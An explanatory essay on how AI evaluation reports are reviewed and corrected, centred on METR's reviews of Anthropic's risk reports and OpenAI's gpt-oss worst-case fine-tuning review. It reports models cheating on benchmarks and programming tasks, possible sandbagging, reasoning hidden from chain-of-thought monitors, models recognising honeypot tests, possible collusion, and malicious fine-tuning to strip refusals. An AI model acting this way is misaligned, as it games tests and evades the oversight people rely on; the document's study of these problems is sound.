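# Peer review of AI evaluation reports and the correction of published findings

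## What an evaluation report claims and where it can go wrong

An AI evaluation report states how people tested an AI model, what they found and what they conclude about its risks. Developers publish these reports when they release models, and governments, customers and researchers rely on them because few outsiders can run the same tests. The reports contain mistakes. Reviewers who did not write a report can point out its mistakes, and anyone who finds one after publication can ask for a correction, a dated and visible change to the published text.

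Some errors in an evaluation report can't be detected by reading it. On February 17, 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 74.72% on BrowseComp, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in which a model searches the web for obscure facts. Seventeen days later, the company lowered the figure to 74.01% in a changelog at the front of its *System Card* (2026) for the model. Its improved cheating detector had found nine more answers that the model had reached by unintended routes, and the original software had counted all nine as correct. The change is small and concerns search skill rather than safety, but even a careful reader of the first version could not have caught the error without the records of the runs.

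### System cards, risk reports and audits

A system card accompanies a model or an update to one and reports the test results. The card for Sonnet 4.6 covers the model's coding, reasoning and computer use, its safeguards against harmful requests, and an alignment assessment (a search for deceptive or otherwise unwanted behavior). It also gives the reasoning behind the release. OpenAI uses the same name for its documents, such as *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026).

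A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months covering all its publicly available models. Each report has to set out how the models might do catastrophic damage, the evidence about what they can do, the protections in place, the remaining risk, and why the benefits justify it. Risk reports overlap a good deal with system cards, which are mostly measurement, but they consist mostly of argument, so the two tend to fail in different places.

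An audit has to be done by outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous checking of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. It separates verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyzes something. Titles don't reliably show which kind of report a document is. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Because METR is an outside body that tests models and reviews developers' safety claims, its document is closer to an audit report than to what Anthropic means by a risk report.

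### From task to conclusion

Most conclusions in evaluation reports depend on a series of steps. Someone sets the model a task, a grader (a person or a program) marks the attempts, an analyst turns the marks into a score, an author summarizes the scores, and someone infers from the summary how much risk the model poses.

A developer might want to know whether its model could break into a company's network without help, so it builds 100 practice servers and has the model attack them. If the model mostly fails, the developer will call the risk low.

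An evaluation can go wrong in its tasks. A technician might make an honest error and misconfigure twelve servers so that nobody could get into them, in which case the model's failures there are no evidence about its skill. The designers might also bias the results by leaving out web servers because earlier models did awkwardly well on them. In a survey, the questions are the tasks, and a leading question does the same harm. For example, "Do you agree that the model cannot yet replace a professional intruder?" encourages respondents to say yes. A milder real case, from METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), is a staff survey with a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

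Grading can go wrong through honest error or bias. If the developer's script looks for an exact password and rejects a correct one because of a stray space after it, that is an honest error. A human grader who knows that the release depends on a low score, and who marks near-successes as failures, is biased in the employer's favour. On a coding benchmark, the same bias would raise the score. A reviewer therefore has to ask which result the developer wanted before judging whether the scores are likely to be too high or too low. The BrowseComp error was also a grading error. On a second BrowseComp score, for several copies of the model working together, Anthropic's detector flagged eleven answers. The company reran those problems with the leaks blocked, and the model still got five of them right, so reaching an answer improperly does not prove that the model could not have reached it properly.

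An honest error in the score might come from using the wrong denominator, as when ten runs crash after the model has already got in and the analyst drops them all. A biased analyst might try five set-ups and report the most convenient result. This is hard to police because several different scores for one model can all be accurate. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with a powerful harness, the set of tools around the model, and 63% with the benchmark's standard one. Forlini also checked archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that Astra's stated hallucination rate, the share of answers with made-up content, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% in little more than a day. OpenAI explained that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the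 exact version of the model, the tools and the run. That is true, and it is a reason to report the uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, in which only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

An author summarizing the intrusion test might write that the model had ten hours per server when it had no time limit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 contained the same kind of error, and Anthropic later changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" (tokens are the chunks of text a model reads and writes). Bias at this link usually comes from selecting which results to feature, as when the overview gives the 8% success rate across all servers but leaves the 40% rate on servers like those of small firms in an appendix.

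The remaining step is the inference about risk. The developer's analyst may honestly reason that a model which fails on practice servers will fail against real companies, forgetting that customers will give it tools that the test withheld. A biased analyst may choose the reassuring reading of an ambiguous result a week before launch. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) explains why this step needs separate scrutiny. Having good grounds for each of two inferences does not guarantee good grounds for combining them, which he writes as Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁). To combine them, the end of one study has to match the start of the next in what was measured, on which cases, under what conditions, with what outcome and over what period, or someone has to supply evidence for the gap. Reynolds cites vendors of legal research software who advertised their tools as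 free of hallucinations because of how they had built them. Researchers later measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

Honest error and bias need different remedies. A second reviewer or a rerun will often expose honest errors, which can skew results in either direction. Repeating a test does not remove bias, because bias skews every run the same way; a test that leaves out the web servers, for example, will give the same reassuring score each time.

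### Who can inspect which link

Four kinds of check recur in the field, and they do not reach the same parts of the chain.

| Check | What happens | Links within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Colleagues at the developer criticize the draft | All of them, in principle |
| External review | Outsiders criticize the report's evidence and reasoning | Summary and inference; the earlier links only where the developer hands over material |
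| Methodology review | Outsiders criticize the design and running of a test that can still change | Task, grader and scoring |
| Independent evaluation | Outsiders run new tests of their own | None directly; the outsiders build a second chain |

Internal reviewers can open the transcripts, but they share an employer, a release date and often a set of assumptions with the authors, which makes it harder for them to object. External reviewers can object more freely but have less evidence to check. No external reviewer who had only the finished card would have caught the nine BrowseComp answers.

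Methodology review suits experiments that outsiders cannot easily repeat. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it once asked outsiders to critique its methods rather than run their own tests, because those tests would have needed infrastructure that few organizations outside the big laboratories have.

Independent evaluation checks the developer's report only indirectly. If outsiders test the model and get a much higher intrusion rate, there is an error somewhere, but the disagreement alone doesn't show where, and the error may be the outsiders' own. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (sending prompts and reading the output), grey-box access (a limited view of the model's internals) and white-box access (a full view,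 with the ability to retrain the model). Most outsiders get only black-box access, and for days rather than weeks. Two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Limited access makes testers more likely to miss a dangerous ability (a false negative), and it can also lead them to overstate one (a false positive). The same organization may both test models and review developers' own assessments. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) lists a test of an OpenAI model before its deployment alongside reviews of companies' risk assessments.

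Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* for more testing by people with no ties to the developer, and they grade evaluators' independence by their contractual relationship with it. The scale has grey areas throughout, but as Longpre and Appel summarize it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, first-party evaluation happens entirely in-house, second-party evaluators work under contract to the developer, and third-party evaluators have no contract with it.

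Not everyone uses the words this way. OpenAI uses "third party" for assessors who sign confidentiality agreements with it and whom it offers to pay, though never on condition of a particular result. Longpre and colleagues would call most of them second parties. Brundage and colleagues also call their auditors third parties, but want them to have deep access to the company under agreed terms. The disagreement matters because the contract that reduces evaluators' independence is usually also what lets them see the early links. A researcher with no contract can publish freely but has to work from the public model and the public report.

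### Flaws in models and errors in reports

Outsiders also find problems in the models themselves, and they describe these with terms from safety engineering and computer security. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a reporting system, uses "flaw" as the broadest term. It defines a flaw as conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, even if no one has been harmed yet or intended harm. An incident is a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. "Vulnerability" has the same definition as "hazard", but security professionals use it for software, while safety engineers speak of hazards.

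The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, defines an incident more narrowly. Its definition, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes, requires certain kinds of actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property or the environment. If a chatbot broke its developer's rules without causing such harm, Longpre and colleagues would count that as an incident, while the OECD would count it as a hazard at most.

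An error in a report is a defect in the document, not the model, and the people who can fix it may not be the people who fix the model. Suppose a developer reports in March that twenty testers spent 400 hours attacking the model's biology filter and that none got through. In June a student posts a jailbreak, a prompt or trick that gets a model past its safeguards, and it works. The model has a flaw and the developer needs to hear about it, but the March report is still correct because the testers did try and fail. The report would be wrong if its author had concluded that no amateur could beat the filter. It would also be wrong if the March logs contained the student's trick and a grader had marked it as a failed attempt.

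A report can be correct when published and later become unreliable. Brundage and colleagues expect this to happen to some audit conclusions within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems. They want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds, and want the finding to lapse automatically once those conditions fail.

One discovery can reveal both a flaw in a safeguard and an error in an earlier claim about risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August 2026 that its screening for dangerous biology had not covered a large body of contractors' conversations for eleven months. It had a model search them, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attack exercises, and staff who read those 62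 found no clearly concerning misuse. Restoring the filters fixed the flaw, but the gap had also undercut an assurance the company had already given, and correcting that error required a revised judgement. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic changed its earlier judgement of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

### When reviewers and readers catch mistakes

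A mistake is easiest to fix at the design stage, when a methodology reviewer can still get the broken servers replaced. While the test runs, staff who read the transcripts can spot odd marks. Internal reviewers then see the draft, and external reviewers may see it too. After publication, corrections have no deadline. Anthropic corrected the token limit for Opus 4.8 in six days and the BrowseComp scores in seventeen, but a fault in a widely used benchmark may not be found until someone reuses it years later. The developer can still amend the report then, but it will have long since made the release decision based on it.

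Much external review comes after release. Anthropic shared drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), but people outside the company were already using the models. When METR (2026) published its review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, the review covered a version dated February 11, and Anthropic had not yet updated the public text. Anthropic's policy makes this order likely. Its risk reports cover models that are already publicly released, and outside reviewers receive a report within a week of the company's board receiving it, with a request to comment within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to work toward finishing external review before the board's review, and that it may require this later.

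## Reviews of company risk reports

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In each review, METR agreed that the risk was low but disagreed with part of Anthropic's argument. Only the first report was still unpublished when METR finished reviewing it.

| Review | What METR reviewed | Public before the review? | Main finding | Changes during the review |
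|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | No, though both models were | Risk very low; some reasoning may be overconfident | Anthropic revised passages on how it trained the model's reasoning, and much else |
| March 2026 | Sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes, in an unrevised version | Risk very low but not negligible; several supporting claims weak | Anthropic's revision settled two significant and six minor issues |
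| May 2026 | Section on automated research in the February 2026 risk report | Yes | Risk very low; the report's evidence inadequate to establish it | METR expected Anthropic to correct a survey result and add a missing word |
| October 2026 | Section on misalignment in the August 2026 risk report | Yes | Risk probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited | METR changed some wording but no conclusions |
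| November 2026 | Section on automated research in the August 2026 risk report | Yes | Risk low, but the models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold | Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's companion assessment |

A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the first two reports, "sabotage" means a harmful action that such a model takes on its own and that contributes to a later catastrophe.

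### How METR grades a report

The reviewers begin by extracting the claims that the report's argument depends on. For the October 2025 review, METR took sixteen from Anthropic's report. Three were overall conclusions, for example that deploying Claude Opus 4 contributes very little to catastrophic risk. Three were general claims about the model, such as that it is unreliable on very complex tasks. Nine each covered one route to disaster, such as poisoning the training data of later models, and the last was that low risk on all nine routes means low risk overall.

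The reviewers then rate the claims on three scales. Adequacy of information measures whether Anthropic presented its evidence clearly or left gaps it could easily have filled. Analytical rigor measures whether the reasoning supports the claim as strongly as Anthropic suggested. Agreement records whether METR thinks the claim has strong support from the report or from anywhere else, so a claim can score poorly on rigor and still get an "agree".

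The reviewers then list their objections and grade each one by its effect on the report's key conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change that conclusion. A significant issue adds real doubt about all or part of a claim but does not change the key conclusion. A critical issue probably does change it.

One significant issue from October 2025 concerned the poisoning of training data. Anthropic had argued that such sabotage would take complex actions, which Opus 4 was bad at. METR replied that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity. The difficulty probably depends on Anthropic's precautions, and without any, current models might be capable of the sabotage. METR still agreed that data poisoning contributed little risk.

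While they grade, the reviewers send Anthropic written questions, talk to its staff and share a draft of their review. Anthropic answers, supplies more evidence or rewrites its report. It then checks the review for confidential material before METR publishes it. The sabotage review for Opus 4.6 took three weeks, compared with almost ten for the pilot. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared its report on February 11, METR returned a draft review on February 25, Anthropic sent a revised report on March 3, and METR had reviews of both versions ready on March 4.

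The grades measure how much an objection threatens a report's conclusion, so they depend on what the reviewers already believe about that conclusion. If METR has other reasons to think a model is harmless, even a large gap in Anthropic's argument will be graded significant at most. The absence of critical issues in the first three reviews is therefore only weak evidence that the reports argued their case well.

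### The checklist and an answer that changed

Reviewers who cannot inspect a company's systems have to take some facts on trust. In 2025 METR used an assurance checklist of the assumptions its assessment depended on. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its measured ability at dangerous tasks. Another was that the model had never been seen to sandbag, or do badly on purpose, at any stage of its training, and that Anthropic had been running monitoring that should have caught it. The checklist also covered tools and settings, because METR needed to know about any that Anthropic knew would improve the model's performance.

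METR published its questions to Anthropic but could not publish the answers. It instead tried to make false answers risky by asking Anthropic to let employees read them, and by asking to interview employees who had not yet seen them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal chat, and METR could contact the volunteers and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account showed no substantial inconsistency with the checklist. The procedure is good, but one interview is a very small test of it. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policy covered the report, and that it had received no reports that it had broken its own safety policy on sabotage.

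The checklist led to one real correction. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

This mattered because Anthropic was relying on the chain of thought to reveal bad intentions. Suppose a model cheats on a programming exercise and writes, "I'll fake the test result." If training penalizes that sentence, the model might stop cheating, or it might keep cheating without writing the sentence. An overseer who reads the reasoning afterwards would see no mention of cheating in either case. METR still raised a significant issue on this point in its final review. It thought Opus 4 could have learned to act on a bad goal almost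 by instinct, without ever spelling it out.

As with the BrowseComp scores, the evidence was in company records rather than in the report, and METR did not see those records either. It got the correction by asking a precise question and then asking for the details behind a reassuring answer. This works only if the company is willing to look again and report what it finds. Anthropic also explained its estimates of how much effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 compared with earlier models, but METR could not directly verify them.

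### Counting what a review fixes

An earlier draft of the October 2025 review had 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version had 9 minor and 3 significant. The drop of eleven is not a count of the errors the review fixed, for two reasons that METR gives in a footnote. Some issues in the final version were new. If two were new, for example, then thirteen of the original issues had gone. Anthropic had also dealt with some issues that METR raised in conversation or other messages, and these may not have appeared in either count.

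The count has other problems. An issue can disappear without any change to the report if the reviewers learn something that answers it. Most of the issues are also disagreements about reasoning, so calling each one an error means assuming that METR was right.

METR kept better records in March 2026. It reviewed the February 11 and March 3 versions of the Opus 4.6 report separately and listed every issue that the revision had removed. METR marked eight issues in the first version as significant and fifteen as minor, and the revision removed two of the significant issues and six of the minor ones. METR also labeled the issues that Anthropic had settled by private correspondence, so readers can tell whether an issue was dropped because the report changed or because the reviewer changed their mind.

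Anthropic trains its models by trial and error in environments, or practice tasks, and had scanned these for anything that might reward a model for seeking power. METR initially considered the report's limited explanation of the scan a significant issue. In one private exchange, Anthropic told METR more about the results, including that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments and that, in a basic check by staff, those had looked no more worrying than the rest. METR then lowered the issue to minor.

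Most of the issues that the revision resolved could be fixed with better writing. For example, METR had complained that Anthropic conflated two claims: that someone would notice a harmful message spreading between copies of the model, and that the spread would do no great harm if nobody noticed. METR had also complained twice that a sentence had no reasoning behind it. The remaining issues usually needed new experiments. For example, Anthropic had not measured how well Opus 4.6 could hide its reasoning after training designed to elicit that ability, which three weeks of redrafting could not fix.

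### What METR doubted about Opus 4.6

The largest remaining disagreement in March was about Anthropic's alignment assessment. Much of the assessment used artificial scenarios, including honeypots, which tempt a model to misbehave when it seems unobserved. METR expected that models could recognize these scenarios as artificial. A model that knows it is being tested may behave well for that reason alone, so testers can learn little from its good behavior until someone has measured how often it recognizes tests and how much that affects its behavior.

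METR had also found cheating outside the assessment. While measuring what the models could do, it detected cheating in 19 runs of Opus 4.6, compared with five of the earlier Opus 4.5. It warned that this comparison is loose because the two sets of runs used different infrastructure and different ways of detecting cheating. METR argued that an assessment that missed these behaviors could have missed others, some of them worse, though it did not think cheating on a programming task showed a plan to cause a catastrophe. It said it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

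Another exchange revealed a measurement problem. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported, so the error likely made the model look more dangerous than it was. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but also slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the report's other experiments. This seems to me a good rule for any reader, because even a harmless error is some evidence of how carefully people checked the rest.

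### Sixteen employees and one missing answer

METR's other main objection in March was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. This objection became the focus of the May review, which covered the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026). That section concerns the risk that a model able to do researchers' work could speed up dangerous science, including the development of even more capable AI. Anthropic had tests for this ability, but its models now did so well on most of them that the tests no longer set a useful upper limit on what the models could do. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

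The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Eleven of the 16 participants chose the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Of the other five, three thought it likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic wrote in the report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

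That was inaccurate. Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and added that this person "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic may well have been right, but a missing answer does not count as a "no". METR proposed saying instead that, after the follow-up, fifteen participants put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer. It graded the miscount as a significant issue.

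METR had repeated part of this mistake itself. In March, it criticized Anthropic for reporting "0 of 16" without mentioning that five people had first answered differently, but it also wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones after the follow-up. METR had the published system card, which disclosed the original answers, but apparently it did not yet have the detail about the fifth person and was relying on the company's summary.

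The survey's design was harder to correct than the miscount. Its lowest answer, "unlikely", covered everything from 0% to just under 50%. If all sixteen people had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have picked "unlikely", and Anthropic could have published the same sentence, even though 40% is far from "very low". METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

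Staff could also see from the survey's title that it concerned ASL-4, a stricter level in Anthropic's safety policy, and from its opening line that their answers were one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The key question was in the table mentioned earlier, about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR saw nothing improper in telling people what a survey is for, but thought the combination might nudge them towards low answers, a concern it graded as minor.

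METR pointed out that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form, though from the summaries it received, it had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Following up only the high answers is a separate problem, because it can skew the result even when everyone is polite and honest. Suppose that two people misread the question as easier than it was and answered too high, while two others misread it as harder and answered too low. If the company contacts only the people with high answers, it corrects the first two errors and misses the others, so the count can only become more reassuring. Anthropic could have avoided this by contacting all sixteen, or a random selection.

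Sixteen people is also a small group. If one in six of all eligible staff thought that the model met the threshold, a random sample of sixteen would include none of them about one time in twenty. The survey also measured opinions, which may be wrong. METR's controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it skeptical that people judge such effects accurately. It was especially skeptical of predictions about what a model could do with better tools when they came from people who had not spent much time with the model.

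### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the case for it

METR still agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It judged whether this conclusion was true separately from whether Anthropic's original report established it. With only the evidence in that report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

METR had also run its own tests of the length of software tasks Opus 4.6 could complete, and it had early results from a coding test called MirrorCode. By the time of the review, the public had been using the model for months, and nobody had credibly reported that it was automating much of any dangerous field of science. Anthropic had privately supplied an analysis of how its staff used the model, along with examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this material helpful but still needed the evidence from outside the company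 to conclude that the risk was very low.

The absence of reports is fairly good evidence that the model cannot replace a research team, since many people would have had reasons to use a model that could, and many would have talked about it. It is weaker evidence about sabotage, because a model that was good at sabotage would also be good at avoiding notice. METR still gave it some weight in March too, writing that it would have been less confident about the sabotage risk if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

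Evidence of this kind arrives too late to inform the decision to release a model. METR acknowledged that without this evidence, it would have asked Anthropic for much more information and graded some issues as critical if the answers had been inadequate. In that case, the same survey, with the same faults, would have received a harsher grade, so METR's grades reflect the available evidence as well as the quality of Anthropic's work.

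The May review also questioned whether it was enough for Anthropic to argue that its model could not fully automate research. METR replied that AI could speed research up enormously while people still chose the direction. Models might write the code, run the experiments and analyze the results, and that could be enough to cause the dangers Anthropic described. Anthropic had also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this likely but wanted an explicit argument for it.

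### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has an updated threshold for automated AI research. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) quotes it as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". This speed-based threshold is closer to METR's concern than one based on full automation, but the timing alone does not establish that METR's criticism led to the change.

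The report also covered Model 2, a model that the public could not use but Anthropic's staff were using heavily to write software and generate training data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had no plans to release it. METR had drawn reassurance from months of public use of Opus 4.6 but could not do so for Model 2, so more depended on the evidence Anthropic could provide.

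METR reviewed two sections of this report. The first was on misalignment, where Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review for METR as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

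Anthropic built its argument in that section from eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent the worst outcomes in many cases. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put much less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Agreement on these grounds will not last long if the models keep improving, because limited ability is the only one of these protections that they would lose as they improve.

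The internal version of the August report also included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR had not reported anything like this in the earlier sabotage reviews. In March, for instance, it had found that redacted material had no large influence on its conclusions.

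METR saw much more material for the second section, which was on automated research. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The review is useful because readers can compare what the company told the public about its research speed with what outsiders concluded from the private figures.

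Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe AI had doubled the pace, Benzinga (2026) reported. It was less confident of this than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

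A company can honestly write that it does not believe AI has doubled the pace of its research, while a reviewer with the same evidence honestly writes that it may have. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company's best estimate is that AI makes its research 1.7 times as fast, but the evidence is consistent with anything from 1.3 to 2.3. Someone who read only the company's statement would probably think the threshold was some way off, while someone who read only the reviewer's would not. When a threshold is meant to give early warning, the upper end of the range matters at least as much as the best estimate.

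METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explained that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. METR did not present the private figures as a simple refutation of Anthropic. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. The public can therefore read METR's conclusion and a description of what is missing, but cannot examine the most important evidence.

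### Review inside Anthropic

Anthropic's own staff also review its risk reports. The Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments, reviewed the 2025 pilot. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published the team's review, by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, alongside METR's in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Both sets of reviewers saw evidence that the public report left out and went through several rounds of revision with its authors. Both accepted the overall risk estimate but doubted some of the arguments and evidence.

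Bowman and colleagues write that drafting the report and working with the two review teams led them to revise their account of the threats substantially. The process also supported changes in how Anthropic trains its models, meant to make the models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. They do not separate the internal team's contributions from METR's. They did not accept every criticism, and thought that more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but they chose to publish rather than wait for consensus.

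Anthropic gives its internal reviewers' work to METR, so the two kinds of review are not fully separate. METR received a draft of the stress-testing review soon after it began its own work on the pilot, and it received internal reviews again for its March and May 2026 reviews. This helps outsiders find weak points quickly, since insiders know where to look. It may also draw outsiders' attention to problems the insiders have already noticed and away from those nobody at the company has thought of.

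The August 2026 report includes another kind of internal review, a section of about two pages titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment", which comes directly after Anthropic's overall judgment of the misalignment risk. A model can read a long report quickly and may spot a contradiction that tired colleagues have missed. But a Claude model was reviewing an argument about whether Claude models can be trusted. People can check and use its objections to steps in the argument whatever its motives, but its approval is worth much less, because a model with hidden goals would also have reason to approve.

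An honest model might also share blind spots with the models it reviews. In March, METR had recommended that Anthropic use several different language models for important checks, such as scanning its training environments, and ideally have people verify the results. Its reasons were that a single model might miss something important and that models might collude. Both reasons apply at least as strongly when a model reviews a report on its own model family.

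## A review that changed the tests

Most of the objections unresolved after METR's reviews of Anthropic called for new experiments, and reviewers of a finished report are usually too late to get them. In 2025 OpenAI invited criticism earlier, while it was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download, run on their own machines and train further. OpenAI cannot withdraw such a model or add safeguards once people have copies, so tests of the released version show little about what a determined attacker could turn it into.

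OpenAI therefore did what an attacker might do, training private copies of the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and to score as high as possible on tests of biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call this malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They wanted to know how close the resulting model would come to "High" capability under OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it.

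### From early draft to new runs

OpenAI chose three reviewers: METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and Daniel Kang, a co-author of several papers on hacking by AI agents. METR, which worked under a confidentiality agreement, published its own account of the review in October 2025. OpenAI first sent the reviewers an early draft of the paper, test transcripts, and a detailed description of the training data and tasks. The transcripts and early results came from o4-mini, a different OpenAI model on which the company had tried out the method.

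The reviewers then questioned OpenAI's researchers for an hour, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and sent written recommendations. After receiving them, OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss, told METR which recommendations it had adopted, and published its account when it released the model on August 5. Because the reviewers had criticized a rehearsal, OpenAI could still change the training data and the tests before the final runs.

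OpenAI had also limited in advance what the reviewers could recommend. A recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk, propose more tests or better elicitation (getting a model to show its full ability), and be something OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR gave no verdict on the model's overall abilities or on whether OpenAI should release it. OpenAI also did not ask what would happen if someone with more money than its imagined attacker, such as a biology start-up, retrained the model and published the result.

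A deadline of 14 business days is reasonable for a company about to release a product, but it rules out slow research. The most direct way to find out whether a model helps novices is to give it to some novices and compare them with others who don't have it, and few people could design, approve and run such a trial in under three weeks. So the fact that the reviewers didn't recommend a trial isn't evidence that they thought the existing tests were enough.

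### Counting what OpenAI adopted

METR made 17 recommendations. Seven concerned elicitation, six proposed further tests, three requested information, and one suggested a safeguard, which an earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines had allowed. METR marked six of the recommendations as highly urgent, whereas in its reviews of Anthropic it graded objections by their effect on a conclusion.

| METR's urgent request | OpenAI's response |
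|---|---|
| Check the robustness of ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory troubleshooting | Fixed faults in the test and reran all the models |
| Train the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added training data on finding mistakes in procedures |
| Show how scores change with more computing effort at test time | Published plots |
| State what computing power, skill and data the attacker has | Defined the attacker in the paper |
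| Separate refusals from failures of ability | Published results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Give clear criteria for High, and justify them and the use of ProtocolQA | Explained why it used ProtocolQA but published no criteria |

METR classed the first five as implemented and the last as partially addressed. It also wrote that OpenAI had counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to eight. OpenAI's model card gives only combined totals for the three reviewers. OpenAI received 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked urgent. The card's appendix lists ten implemented items, so one presumably covers two recommendations.

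The request for criteria most likely explains the gap between nine and eight. OpenAI listed the request as implemented, saying it had clarified the criteria and kept ProtocolQA as a required test, but METR had wanted to see the criteria themselves. A developer may count a recommendation as adopted once it has acted on it, while a reviewer may wait until the concern is resolved. Both counts can be honest, and so can METR's statement that OpenAI had at least partially addressed all six urgent items. Readers can learn little from a total unless they can also see what the reviewer requested and what the developer did.

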